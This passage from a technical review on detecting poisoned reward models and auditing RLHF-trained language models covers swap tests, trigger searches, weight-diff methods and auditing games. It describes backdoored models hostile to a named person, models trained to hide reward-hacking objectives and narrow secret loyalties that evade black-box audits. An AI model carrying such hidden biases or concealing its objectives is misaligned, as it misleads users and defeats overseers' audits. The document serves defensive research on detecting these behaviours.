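All these filters judge pairs by their content. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a form of sentiment poisoning in supervised fine-tuning that survived all 11 data filters they tested. They did not try it on preference pairs, so its relevance to reward models is untested. They recommend combining data checks with provenance records and audits of the trained model.

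A provenance record lists who wrote each pair's prompt, which person or model wrote the replies, who chose between them, and when the pair entered the dataset. A developer can also store a digital fingerprint of the whole file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file later. The fingerprint would reveal that someone had added pairs to a trusted dataset after publication, however natural the pairs looked. It would not help if the poisoned pairs were already there when the developer took the fingerprint.

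Records of who submitted each pair and when would also make name counts more informative. If 1,500 mentions of Pfizer came from hundreds of annotators over two years, an innocent explanation is likely. If they all came from one account in one week, the developer can remove everything from that account, including any poisoned pairs that the count missed.

Trusted sources cost more mainly because developers must give up free data to use them. As Baumgärtner and colleagues note, developers use public datasets because hiring people to compare replies is expensive. At one comparison a minute, the rate assumed earlier, relabelling the HH-RLHF subset would take about 730 hours and relabelling SHP about 5,800. Having a second person check each label would double that. A record of where labels came from sometimes adds little, as with SHP, whose labels come from the votes of anonymous Reddit readers.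 A company that collects ratings from its own users could trace them to accounts, but it would have to keep personal data for longer and protect it.

*Best-of-Venom* advises using separate sources for fine-tuning and reward-model data, which takes less work because only the reward-model data need careful tracking. Even complete records of a pair's origin don't show whether a known annotator labelled it honestly, and they don't protect against alignment tampering, which needs no false labels. They are also of little use to a developer who downloads a reward model without its training data.

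## Testing the reward model before it is used

A developer who downloads a reward model may never see its training data, but can still test it by giving it replies to score. The usual test measures accuracy on preference pairs held back from training, which a narrow bias hardly changes. In the version of HH-RLHF that Fu and colleagues used, only 38 of 160,800 chosen replies name Starbucks. At that rate, a test set of 2,200 pairs, the size Rando and Tramèr used, would contain about 0.5 such replies on average. Ranking one pair wrongly would lower accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, well within the test's margin of error of about 2 points.

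*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), an early study of contradictory reward scores, points out that the same is true of a triggered preference. A developer therefore needs test pairs about the entity itself.

### Changing only the name or the tone

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test for gender and race in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They added a short statement such as "I am a woman." to the start of one of two identical replies and recorded which one the reward model scored higher. A model unaffected by the statement should score each one higher about half the time.

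One reward model, trained on Reddit questions about legal advice from the SHP dataset, ranked 79% of ordinary pairs correctly, close to the best published result of about 81%. Its accuracy gave no sign that it favored replies beginning with "I am a woman." It preferred a reply with that opening to the same reply without it in 98.8% of cases, and to the same reply beginning with "I am a man." in 90.5%.

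A developer can adapt the test to a company by changing one thing at a time.

| Difference between the two replies | What a preference would suggest |
|---|---|
| One adds a favourable remark about the company | The model rewards bringing the company up |
| One names the company, the other a different one | The model favours this company over the other |
| One praises the company, the other criticises it | The model favours one tone toward the company |

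An added remark also makes the reply longer and perhaps less relevant. Swapping names can make a true statement false, such as one about where a company was founded. A rival is a poor control if the bias has spread to it, as happened with Coca-Cola and Pepsi in *Best-of-Venom*, so the developer should include companies from other industries.

The comparison of tones has a different problem, because many reward models prefer positive language whatever the subject. Repeating it with a second company and subtracting, as in the earlier likelihood comparison, removes most of this effect. If r is the score, the developer calculates

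[ r(A praised) − r(A criticised) ] − [ r(B praised) − r(B criticised) ]

A positive result means that the model rewards praise of A, relative to criticism, more than it does for B.

The share of pairs won doesn't show how strong a preference is, so Kumar and colleagues also attached the statements to replies of unequal quality. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when "I am a woman." preceded the worse reply and nothing preceded the better one. It fell by only 9 points when "I am a man." preceded the better reply and "I am a woman." still preceded the worse one, although the model had preferred "woman" to "man" in nine out of ten pairs of otherwise identical replies. A developer could similarly add praise for a company to the worse reply in ordinary test pairs and count how many rankings change.

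Their percentages may overstate what a typical reward model would do. Their models take both replies as a single input, while most reward models score each reply separately. When the input contains two replies that differ in only one sentence, the model may give that sentence unusual weight.

### How many pairs the test needs

The calculations in this part are illustrative. Suppose the reward model really prefers the reply that favours the company in a share p of all possible pairs, and the developer wants to distinguish p from 50%. The approximate number of independent pairs is

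n = ( a · √(0.5 · 0.5) + b · √(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

The value of a depends on the false alarm rate the developer accepts, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The value of b depends on the power, the chance of detecting a preference that exists, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With these values, the formula gives 194 pairs for a true preference of 60%.

A developer who doesn't suspect any particular entity might test 1,000 companies, groups and people. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about 50 entities would fail by chance even if the model favoured none of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. This raises the critical value *a* to about 4.06 and the number of pairs to about 600 for each entity, or 600,000 in all.

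| True preference | Pairs to test one entity | Pairs per entity when testing 1,000 | Total for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | about 2,400 | 2.4 million |
| 60% | 194 | about 600 | 600,000 |
| 70% | 47 | about 150 | 150,000 |

Strong poisoning is much easier to find. The reward models in *Best-of-Venom* preferred the planted tone in about 92% of pairs. Even with the correction, about 35 pairs per entity would usually reveal a preference of 90%. A less strict correction also reduces the number of pairs needed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used to compare stereotypes, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged entities. That suits a first search, since people will examine those entities anyway.

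The pairs must be independent, which is easy to get wrong. If a developer writes 60 prompts and makes ten slightly different pairs from each, the results within each group of ten will be similar. If the correlation within groups is 0.3, the 600 pairs carry about as much information as 162 independent ones.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. A reward model scores a whole prompt and reply in one pass, while a language model needs about 300 sequential passes to write a 300-token reply, which a person or another model must then judge. The 600,000 pairs require 1.2 million scores but no new text from the policy. One set of 600 templates could also work for many entities, as long as the sentences make sense with each name.

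### Why 50% is often the wrong baseline

The calculation assumes that a clean reward model would prefer each reply half the time, but replies that differ in a name or remark often differ in quality too. Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge matched replies with and without their repeated keyword, and it preferred the reply without the keyword in 79.4% of pairs. The four outside reward models mentioned earlier scored the reply with the keyword higher in at most 30.3% of pairs. The biased reward model did so in 76.9%, which is only 27 points above 50% but at least 46 points above the outside models, a reasonable baseline.

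A reward model that scored 50% on those pairs would have passed a test against 50%, despite favouring the keyword far more than the others did. Such a test would also have wrongly flagged the clean SHP model in *Best-of-Venom* as poisoned, because that model already preferred the planted replies in about 65% of pairs.

Ordinary flaws in a reward model also affect its baseline scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence, answer order and the writing styles of particular language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph count to the features that can affect a score. If the praise in a test is longer or more confident than the criticism, the model may prefer it for those reasons alone.

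A developer can hold known features constant but has to find the others first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for them by editing replies and checking how the preference changes. In 50 pairs scored by one Mistral-based reward model, it identified six features that might raise scores without improving the reply, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Both could raise the score of a reply that mentions a famous company's award-winning products.

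### Scoring every possible one-word reply

A developer can also search more broadly, without choosing entities in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The six models built on Llama have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens and the four built on Gemma have about 256,000, so this one prompt required about 1.8 million scores. That is more than the illustrative test of 1,000 entities would require, though each reply was only one token long.

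The models' rankings differed considerably, even between two models from the same developer. One ranked versions of "love" and "wonder" near the top, and its lowest-ranked words were mostly slurs and words for violence. The other ranked versions of "freedom" near the top, and its lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of computer code.

The team also had the models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, many with multi-word names. They compared these rankings with a human ranking based on 1.8 million choices by visitors to a public voting site. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55 means that two reward models put only about 78% of item pairs in the same order, so a disagreement between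 them about one company is weak evidence that either was poisoned.

When the team asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, as they should, but the ranking was not simply the reverse of the first one. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both. A tester should therefore ask for both the best and the worst company. A name that scores low on both questions may be one that the model avoids, while a low score for "best" and a high score for "worst" suggests negative sentiment toward the company.

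Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The trend was statistically significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing, in eight for the greatest and in seven for the worst. After the team controlled for each word's sentiment, it was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. A well-known brand may therefore have some advantage over an obscure one, but the evidence for positive questions is mixed.

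Several reward models gave very low scores to words for identity groups. Human voters ranked "Black people" about 200th among the Wikipedia items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. In a separate search for short strings, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. The team suggests that these groups appear disproportionately in rejected replies in safety data, so the models learn to penalise any mention of them. The low scores on both questions fit this explanation, but the team did not have the training data to confirm it.

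One-word answers reveal little about how a reward model scores a full reply. "Pfizer" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and its score doesn't show whether the model would reward a sentence praising Pfizer at the end of advice about bread. A search of single tokens also misses the many names that take several tokens, and testing every two-token reply on a Gemma vocabulary would require about 66 billion scores. The team searched for longer replies by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score, but this produced mostly ungrammatical strings that a policy would rarely write. Scoring one-word answers is best suited to suggesting names to test in complete replies.

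### Demographic leanings without an attack

Elle compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The models scored each possible answer, and Elle converted the scores r(q, c) for question q into a distribution of opinions:

share for answer c = exp( r(q, c) ) / sum of exp( r(q, c′) ) over all answers c′

Elle then measured how closely this distribution matched each group's answers. The ranking of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

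How well a model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. On a second dataset, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that range may come from how scores are converted into a distribution. Doubling all of a model's scores keeps its preferences in the same order but makes the distribution more extreme, and reward models use very different scales. The order of the groups depends less on the conversion, so it is better evidence of a shared leaning.

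Elle also tested for stereotypes by giving the models a sentence about a person and three continuations: one stereotyped, one contrary to the stereotype and one unrelated. Two models favoured the stereotyped continuation. Three others chose about equally among all three, which suggests they didn't understand the text well enough for this to count as fairness. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the figures may not describe newer reward models.

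Nobody has reported that an attacker poisoned any of these models, so a similar leaning toward a company in a swap test would not show that someone had planted it.

An unexplained preference for one company is a good reason to reject a reward model, so a developer can often act without knowing whether the preference was planted deliberately. A developer who has the training data can also try to reduce the bias. Kumar and colleagues retrained a model on three copies of each pair, adding random identity statements in front of both replies and keeping the original label. The statements then affected accuracy much less, and accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Adding random company names might weaken a planted preference in the same way, but nobody has tested this, and it can't be done for a model downloaded without its training data.

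### Choosing another reward model for comparison

Developers seldom know how an unpoisoned reward model would score the pairs, so they can run the same pairs through a second reward model for comparison. The most informative comparison is with a model built from the same language model but trained on preference data that the attacker could not reach.

Reward models inherit some preferences from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from different language models, using the same data and settings. Those built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". This gap narrowed early in training but closed only with roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more.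 Models built on Qwen still differed from the other two groups after 100,000 pairs.

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite pattern for identity statements. The language models they tested had different leanings before preference training, but nearly all favoured the same statements after training on SHP. The two results are compatible if preference data override the starting model's leanings on subjects where the data are consistent and leave them mostly unchanged elsewhere. Clean preference data contain few comparisons about any one company, so how a reward model scores text about that company may depend largely on pretraining. Two clean reward models built on different language models could then score text about Tesla differently for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

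An earlier version of the same reward model often shares its starting model and most of its data, so a sudden change in how the newer version rates one company points to something the developer added since. Comparing the two versions cannot reveal poison that was already in the earlier one. The comparison should use the share of pairs won rather than raw scores, because raw scores can shift between versions. Skywork published two versions of a reward model built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their average scores for the one-word answers were −30.4 and −9.3.

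A developer can compare or average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. This helps if the models learned from different sources, because a single poisoned model would then disagree with the rest. If they all learned from the same preference pairs, as the models averaged in WARM did, and those pairs are one-sided, they will agree on the planted preference, and their agreement will falsely reassure the developer.

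Reward models from different developers may share training data. According to Christian and colleagues, the published GRM family of reward models was trained on a mixture of open datasets and then on Skywork's preference data. Comparing a GRM model with one of Skywork's own would probably miss poison in the data they share. If both gave praise of a company the higher score in 88% of pairs, the measured difference would be zero.

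A measured baseline also has sampling error. In the earlier illustration, distinguishing 60% from a known 50% took 194 pairs. Distinguishing a suspect model at 60% from a reference model at 50% takes about 388 pairs per model if the two models score different samples. Giving both models the same pairs usually reduces this number, because their results tend to be correlated.

Sometimes no trustworthy reference model exists. *ToxScreen* (2026), which concerns finished language models, assumes that a defender has neither a clean model nor the training data. Without a reference, the developer of a policy could compare the reward model's scores for the suspect company with its scores for dozens of others. An extreme result would justify a closer look, but a famous or controversial company may have extreme scores for reasons other than poisoning.

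### Detecting backdoors in reward models

Little published work tests backdoor detection on reward models, and the closest studies from 2026 do not look for planted opinions about companies or people. The closest of these, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), studies small input changes, including backdoor triggers, that reverse a reward model's preference even though the better reply stays the same. A known trigger is easy to test by scoring the two replies with and without it and checking whether their order changes.

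The study also trains a detector on the reward model's internal features. It extracts these with a sparse autoencoder, the tool *SAFER* used to find questionable training pairs. Inputs that reverse the preference activate a distinct set of features, and suppressing those features reduces the errors without retraining. But the detector is trained on examples of altered inputs, so training it requires a known trigger. The study tests safety and factual accuracy, and a reversal caused by an unknown entity might involve other features.

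*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) presents a method that targets reward hacking in general and needs no known trigger. It trains a policy to find replies that earn undeserved rewards from a fixed reward model, and an auditor to recognise those replies from the reward model's internal representations. The policy might find that praising one company earns extra reward, but nothing in its training favours that exploit over an easier one, such as writing longer replies.

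Trigger inversion, an older approach, searches for an input pattern that pushes a suspect model toward a chosen output. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says it performed acceptably in more than half of a research programme's test rounds. The report warns that the method can work poorly when a trigger looks like ordinary data, as a company's name does. The inversion methods in the report also aim at a fixed target label, whereas a reward model returns only a score.

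The simple swap test has an advantage over these methods when the company's name is the trigger, because every test pair about the company contains it. If the attacker chose an unrelated word, the developer would also have to test candidate trigger words. With 10,000 candidates, the 600,000 pairs would become 6 billion, before any correction for the extra comparisons.

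## Auditing the trained language model

A developer whose tests failed to detect poisoning in the reward model can still examine the language model trained with it. Customers and outside researchers can usually examine only the language model. How much any of them can find depends on whether they already suspect that a particular entity is the target and on how much access they have to the model.

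In a known-target audit, the auditor suspects that the model is biased about a particular company, group or person, and compares its answers about that target with a suitable baseline. In an unknown-target audit, the auditor must find both the target and the bias. In either kind of audit, an auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, while one who has the weights can also compute the probability the model assigns to any text and inspect its activations as it processes the text.

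### When the target is also the trigger

*ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, contains about 800 backdoored models built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but lacks the training data and a clean reference model, and doesn't know whether anyone poisoned the model.

In most of these models, the trigger is a word, phrase or writing style in the prompt. In the entity-steering case, the trigger is the target himself, Elon Musk. The team trained models to write negatively about him whenever he came up, and neutrally about other subjects. When asked to explain Tesla's manufacturing strategy, one model wrote about Musk's failings, although the prompt didn't name him.

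Success here means conditional sentiment, the share of replies discussing Musk that are negative. The test used 60 prompts that named him and 100 that did not, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the replies. The table compares the Musk attack with ToxScreen's general sentiment attack, in which an inserted trigger makes the model negative about whatever the user asked. Each figure is for the strongest backdoor of its kind.

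| Model | Negative about Musk, prompt about him | Same model, other prompts | Negative in general, with trigger | Same model, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 0% | 83% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 0% | 85% | 1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 92% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0% | 71% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 0% | 75% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

Entity steering was the only one of ToxScreen's four kinds of attack that succeeded more than half the time on all six models. The figures in the third column are low because replies to prompts about other subjects seldom discuss Musk, so the judge had almost nothing to label as hostile to him. They show that the models didn't attack him unprompted, but they are no baseline for how a clean model would have answered the 60 prompts about him. The missing baseline matters little when 97% of replies are hostile,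 but a milder bias would be hard to identify without it.

The rates are much higher than most of those for planted criticism in *Best-of-Venom*. This is unsurprising, because ToxScreen's models learned from examples of the criticism itself, usually at a poison rate of 10%, and were then asked about the target.

### Searching for a trigger

ToxScreen's most successful detection method, the token look-up, is also its simplest. The team assembled about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17.

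Some failures were combinations in which the model had barely learned the backdoor, so there was little to find. Others occurred because the models misbehaved too easily. In one Qwen3-4B model meant to label harmful prompts as unsafe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so ranking first was not evidence that a string was the real trigger. In another, so many random strings overcame the model's refusals that the real trigger ranked 345th. ToxScreen suggests treating such a fragile model as suspicious in itself, which is sensible, though ordinary poor training could also produce one.

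Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a trigger. The basic version looks for a short string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. It uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would help most, tries the promising ones and repeats. But many strings can make a model reply this way even without a backdoor, and any of them satisfies the search objective. The search ended on these general-purpose strings each time. A variant that targeted the attacker's particular behaviour, including hostility to the named person, did no better.

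The look-up avoided this problem because the trigger was already in the pool, and the team inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied during training. A real auditor would know neither the word nor the position. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include any given token about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million replies and would still miss a trigger that works only as a phrase of two or more tokens. The experiment is good evidence that an effective trigger stands out once somebody tries it, but it provides little evidence about how likely an auditor is to try it.

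ToxScreen also offers a way to separate triggers from general-purpose strings. It computes a quantity σ₁, which measures how strongly a small change to the input alters the weights' influence on the behaviour, and then takes the ratio

ratio = σ₁(prompt with the candidate) / σ₁(prompt alone)

A backdoor seems to bypass the weights that normally control the behaviour, which makes σ₁ fall. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The filter only sorts an existing list of candidates, so it can't find a trigger that isn't on the list.

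### What a search can find when the trigger is a person

The 14-of-28 figure pools several kinds of attack, so it is not a detection rate for entity steering. *ToxScreen* describes entity steering as invisible to any search over tokens, and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. The attack inserts no word for a search to recover, and the look-up can't score its candidates until someone tells the judge which entity's treatment to assess.

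A defender who knows which person is targeted can usually detect the bias with a few questions. The weakest of the six models was hostile in 55% of its replies about Musk, so the chance that ten independent questions about him would draw no hostile reply is 0.45¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. A bias that appeared in only 10% of replies would go undetected about 35% of the time with ten questions, so auditing for a subtle attack takes more questions but not an elaborate method.

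The claim that the attack is invisible without a suspect also seems too strong. An auditor could go through a list of names instead of tokens. Ten questions about each of 10,000 people would take 100,000 replies, while the look-up needed about 3.6 million for each combination it tested. The sweep would produce false alarms, and the auditor would have to check each one with more questions and a better baseline. It would also miss anyone who wasn't on the list. ToxScreen did not try such a sweep.

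The auditor might not need the exact name. ToxScreen trained one set of models to drop their refusals when a prompt referred to Joe Biden. In Llama-3.1-8B, references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered this behavior, up to 97% of the time. If a bias against a person spreads in the same way, a question about someone similar could expose it.

Ordinary benchmarks may also give some warning. Entity and sentiment steering raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 points, while average scores across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of normal. ToxScreen recommends watching for such shifts, but it measured them against matched clean models, which the defender in its scenario doesn't have.

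### Poison that arrives through fine-tuning or through rewards

ToxScreen provides no evidence about models that learned from a poisoned reward, because all its backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning. A black-box test should reveal a policy's hostility toward a person regardless of how the policy was trained. Methods that inspect weights may not work as well on these models, because reinforcement learning may change the weights differently than supervised fine-tuning does.

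There is some evidence for a related method, Watch the Weights. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which they changed most. It then flags any prompt that activates those directions unusually strongly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that researchers tested it on models poisoned through RLHF as well as on fine-tuned ones, and that it caught up to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1%.

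*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports results ranging from 56% to 100% and adds that the method only detects behaviour that its sample of prompts brings out. Detecting an attack on one company's reputation would therefore require a prompt about that company.

Khilar's own method measures, without running the suspect model, how strongly the change in its early weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the most unusual score. The raw scores are nearly useless because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by comparing each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. With this correction, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

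The method needs a trusted original model and several clean fine-tunes, and an attacker who knows about it can evade it. Khilar tested it on a synthetic task, with models of less than a billion parameters and phrases that had no other purpose. A well-known name would be harder to audit, since clean training data could also change how a model responds to it.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

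A developer who trains a policy keeps the version from before reinforcement learning, because the KL penalty requires it. Comparing the two versions isolates what the rewards changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with the scores that a language model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For each token v after a text x, they compute

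change(v) = score in the new model(v, x) − score in the old model(v, x)

With the default settings, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web pages. At each of the 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The auditor doesn't need to suspect anything in advance, and the web pages don't have to be related to the planted behaviour. The method needs the models' scores but not their weights, though both models must divide text into the same tokens.

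In a test on models trained to believe false claims about baking, the method found more relevant tokens than an earlier approach based on internal activations, even when the planted documents made up a third of the training text and the rest was ordinary. The attacks on reward models mostly used poison rates of 5% or less, so a planted name could leave a much fainter trace.

Comparing versions also offers a substitute for a reward-model test after DPO, where no separate reward model exists. For two replies A and B to the same prompt, the DPO equation from the first section gives

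r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · [ log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) ]

Suppose that DPO made a reply praising a company 30 times as probable as before, and a matching neutral reply 3 times as probable. The logarithms of these two factors differ by about 2.3, so the training acted as if a reward model had scored the praise 2.3β points higher. A developer could use such differences in the name and tone swap tests described for reward models. The calculation follows from the mathematics of DPO, but Kocher and colleagues didn't test it as an audit. It would share the weakness of the likelihood comparisons described earlier.

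The result also depends on which earlier version the trained model is compared with. If an attacker also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, as in *Best-of-Venom*, the version from before reinforcement learning already contains part of the bias, so the comparison won't show that part. A comparison with the pretrained model would show it, along with everything else the developer taught the model.

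### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test of an unknown-target audit is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later described it. The organisers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those biases in its replies, and finally to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

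The replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, resisted black-box methods better than the original model did. In one such method, an auditor prompts the model to continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour instead of answering as the assistant. Marks and colleagues found that 11.4% of these samples revealed something about the biases. In the replication, the rate was close to zero once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

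Diff Mining did better on the replication. Kocher and colleagues report that a single pass over ordinary web pages produced tokens connected with at least a third of the 52 biases. "AI" was among the tokens with the largest increases at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in one bias) at 14.9%, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Other reference texts revealed other biases. Multilingual text produced colour words, matching a bias about replies in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", matching one about probabilities.

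Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without the list would have seen "chocolate" among much less informative tokens, including "for" at 7.7% and the placeholder "XYZ" at 10.4%. From "Kotlin", the auditor would have had a subject to investigate, but could not have told that the bias concerned one feature of Kotlin code. The result is also not directly comparable with the teams' success, because the teams had to identify the hidden objective, whereas Diff Mining only supplied clues. Kocher and colleagues present the method as a first step in an audit, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

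The method may also fail to reveal planted sentiment. A poisoned policy that mentioned Pfizer everywhere might well show a rise in the token "Pfizer", but the rise would be the same whether the policy praised the company or attacked it. A policy that changed only its tone, and only when users asked about Pfizer, might show no change on general web pages. Since the choice of reference text affected which biases appeared, an auditor could try pages about many companies and look for words of praise or blame after each name, but this approach is untested.

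The game's model had also been trained on documents that explicitly described its biases. One of the biases that Diff Mining found, about colours, was left out of the later training to exploit them, so the documents alone may have been enough to leave the trace. A policy trained against a poisoned reward model would not have been trained on such descriptions.

### Audits that start without a suspect

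AuditBench provides some evidence on how much this difference matters. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it. Some learned the behaviour from documents about it and others from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model and submit ten guesses, and they counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

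With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools, though some helped on particular models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A policy shaped by a reward model probably has training data closer to the second group's, although it may not have been trained to conceal anything.

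Two of the behaviours resemble planted sentiment. One made the model criticise proposals to regulate AI whenever a user discussed specific legislation. In one version trained on documents, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. It was found in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and so led the investigator to ask about the subject. With each of two black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15 runs.

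The other behaviour made the model give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The investigator rarely found it through conversation, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version, when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew whom to ask about.

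These successes depended on the model revealing its target in some way. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits were unreliable on models with a narrow loyalty to one principal. Detection remained low even when the auditor knew who the principal was.
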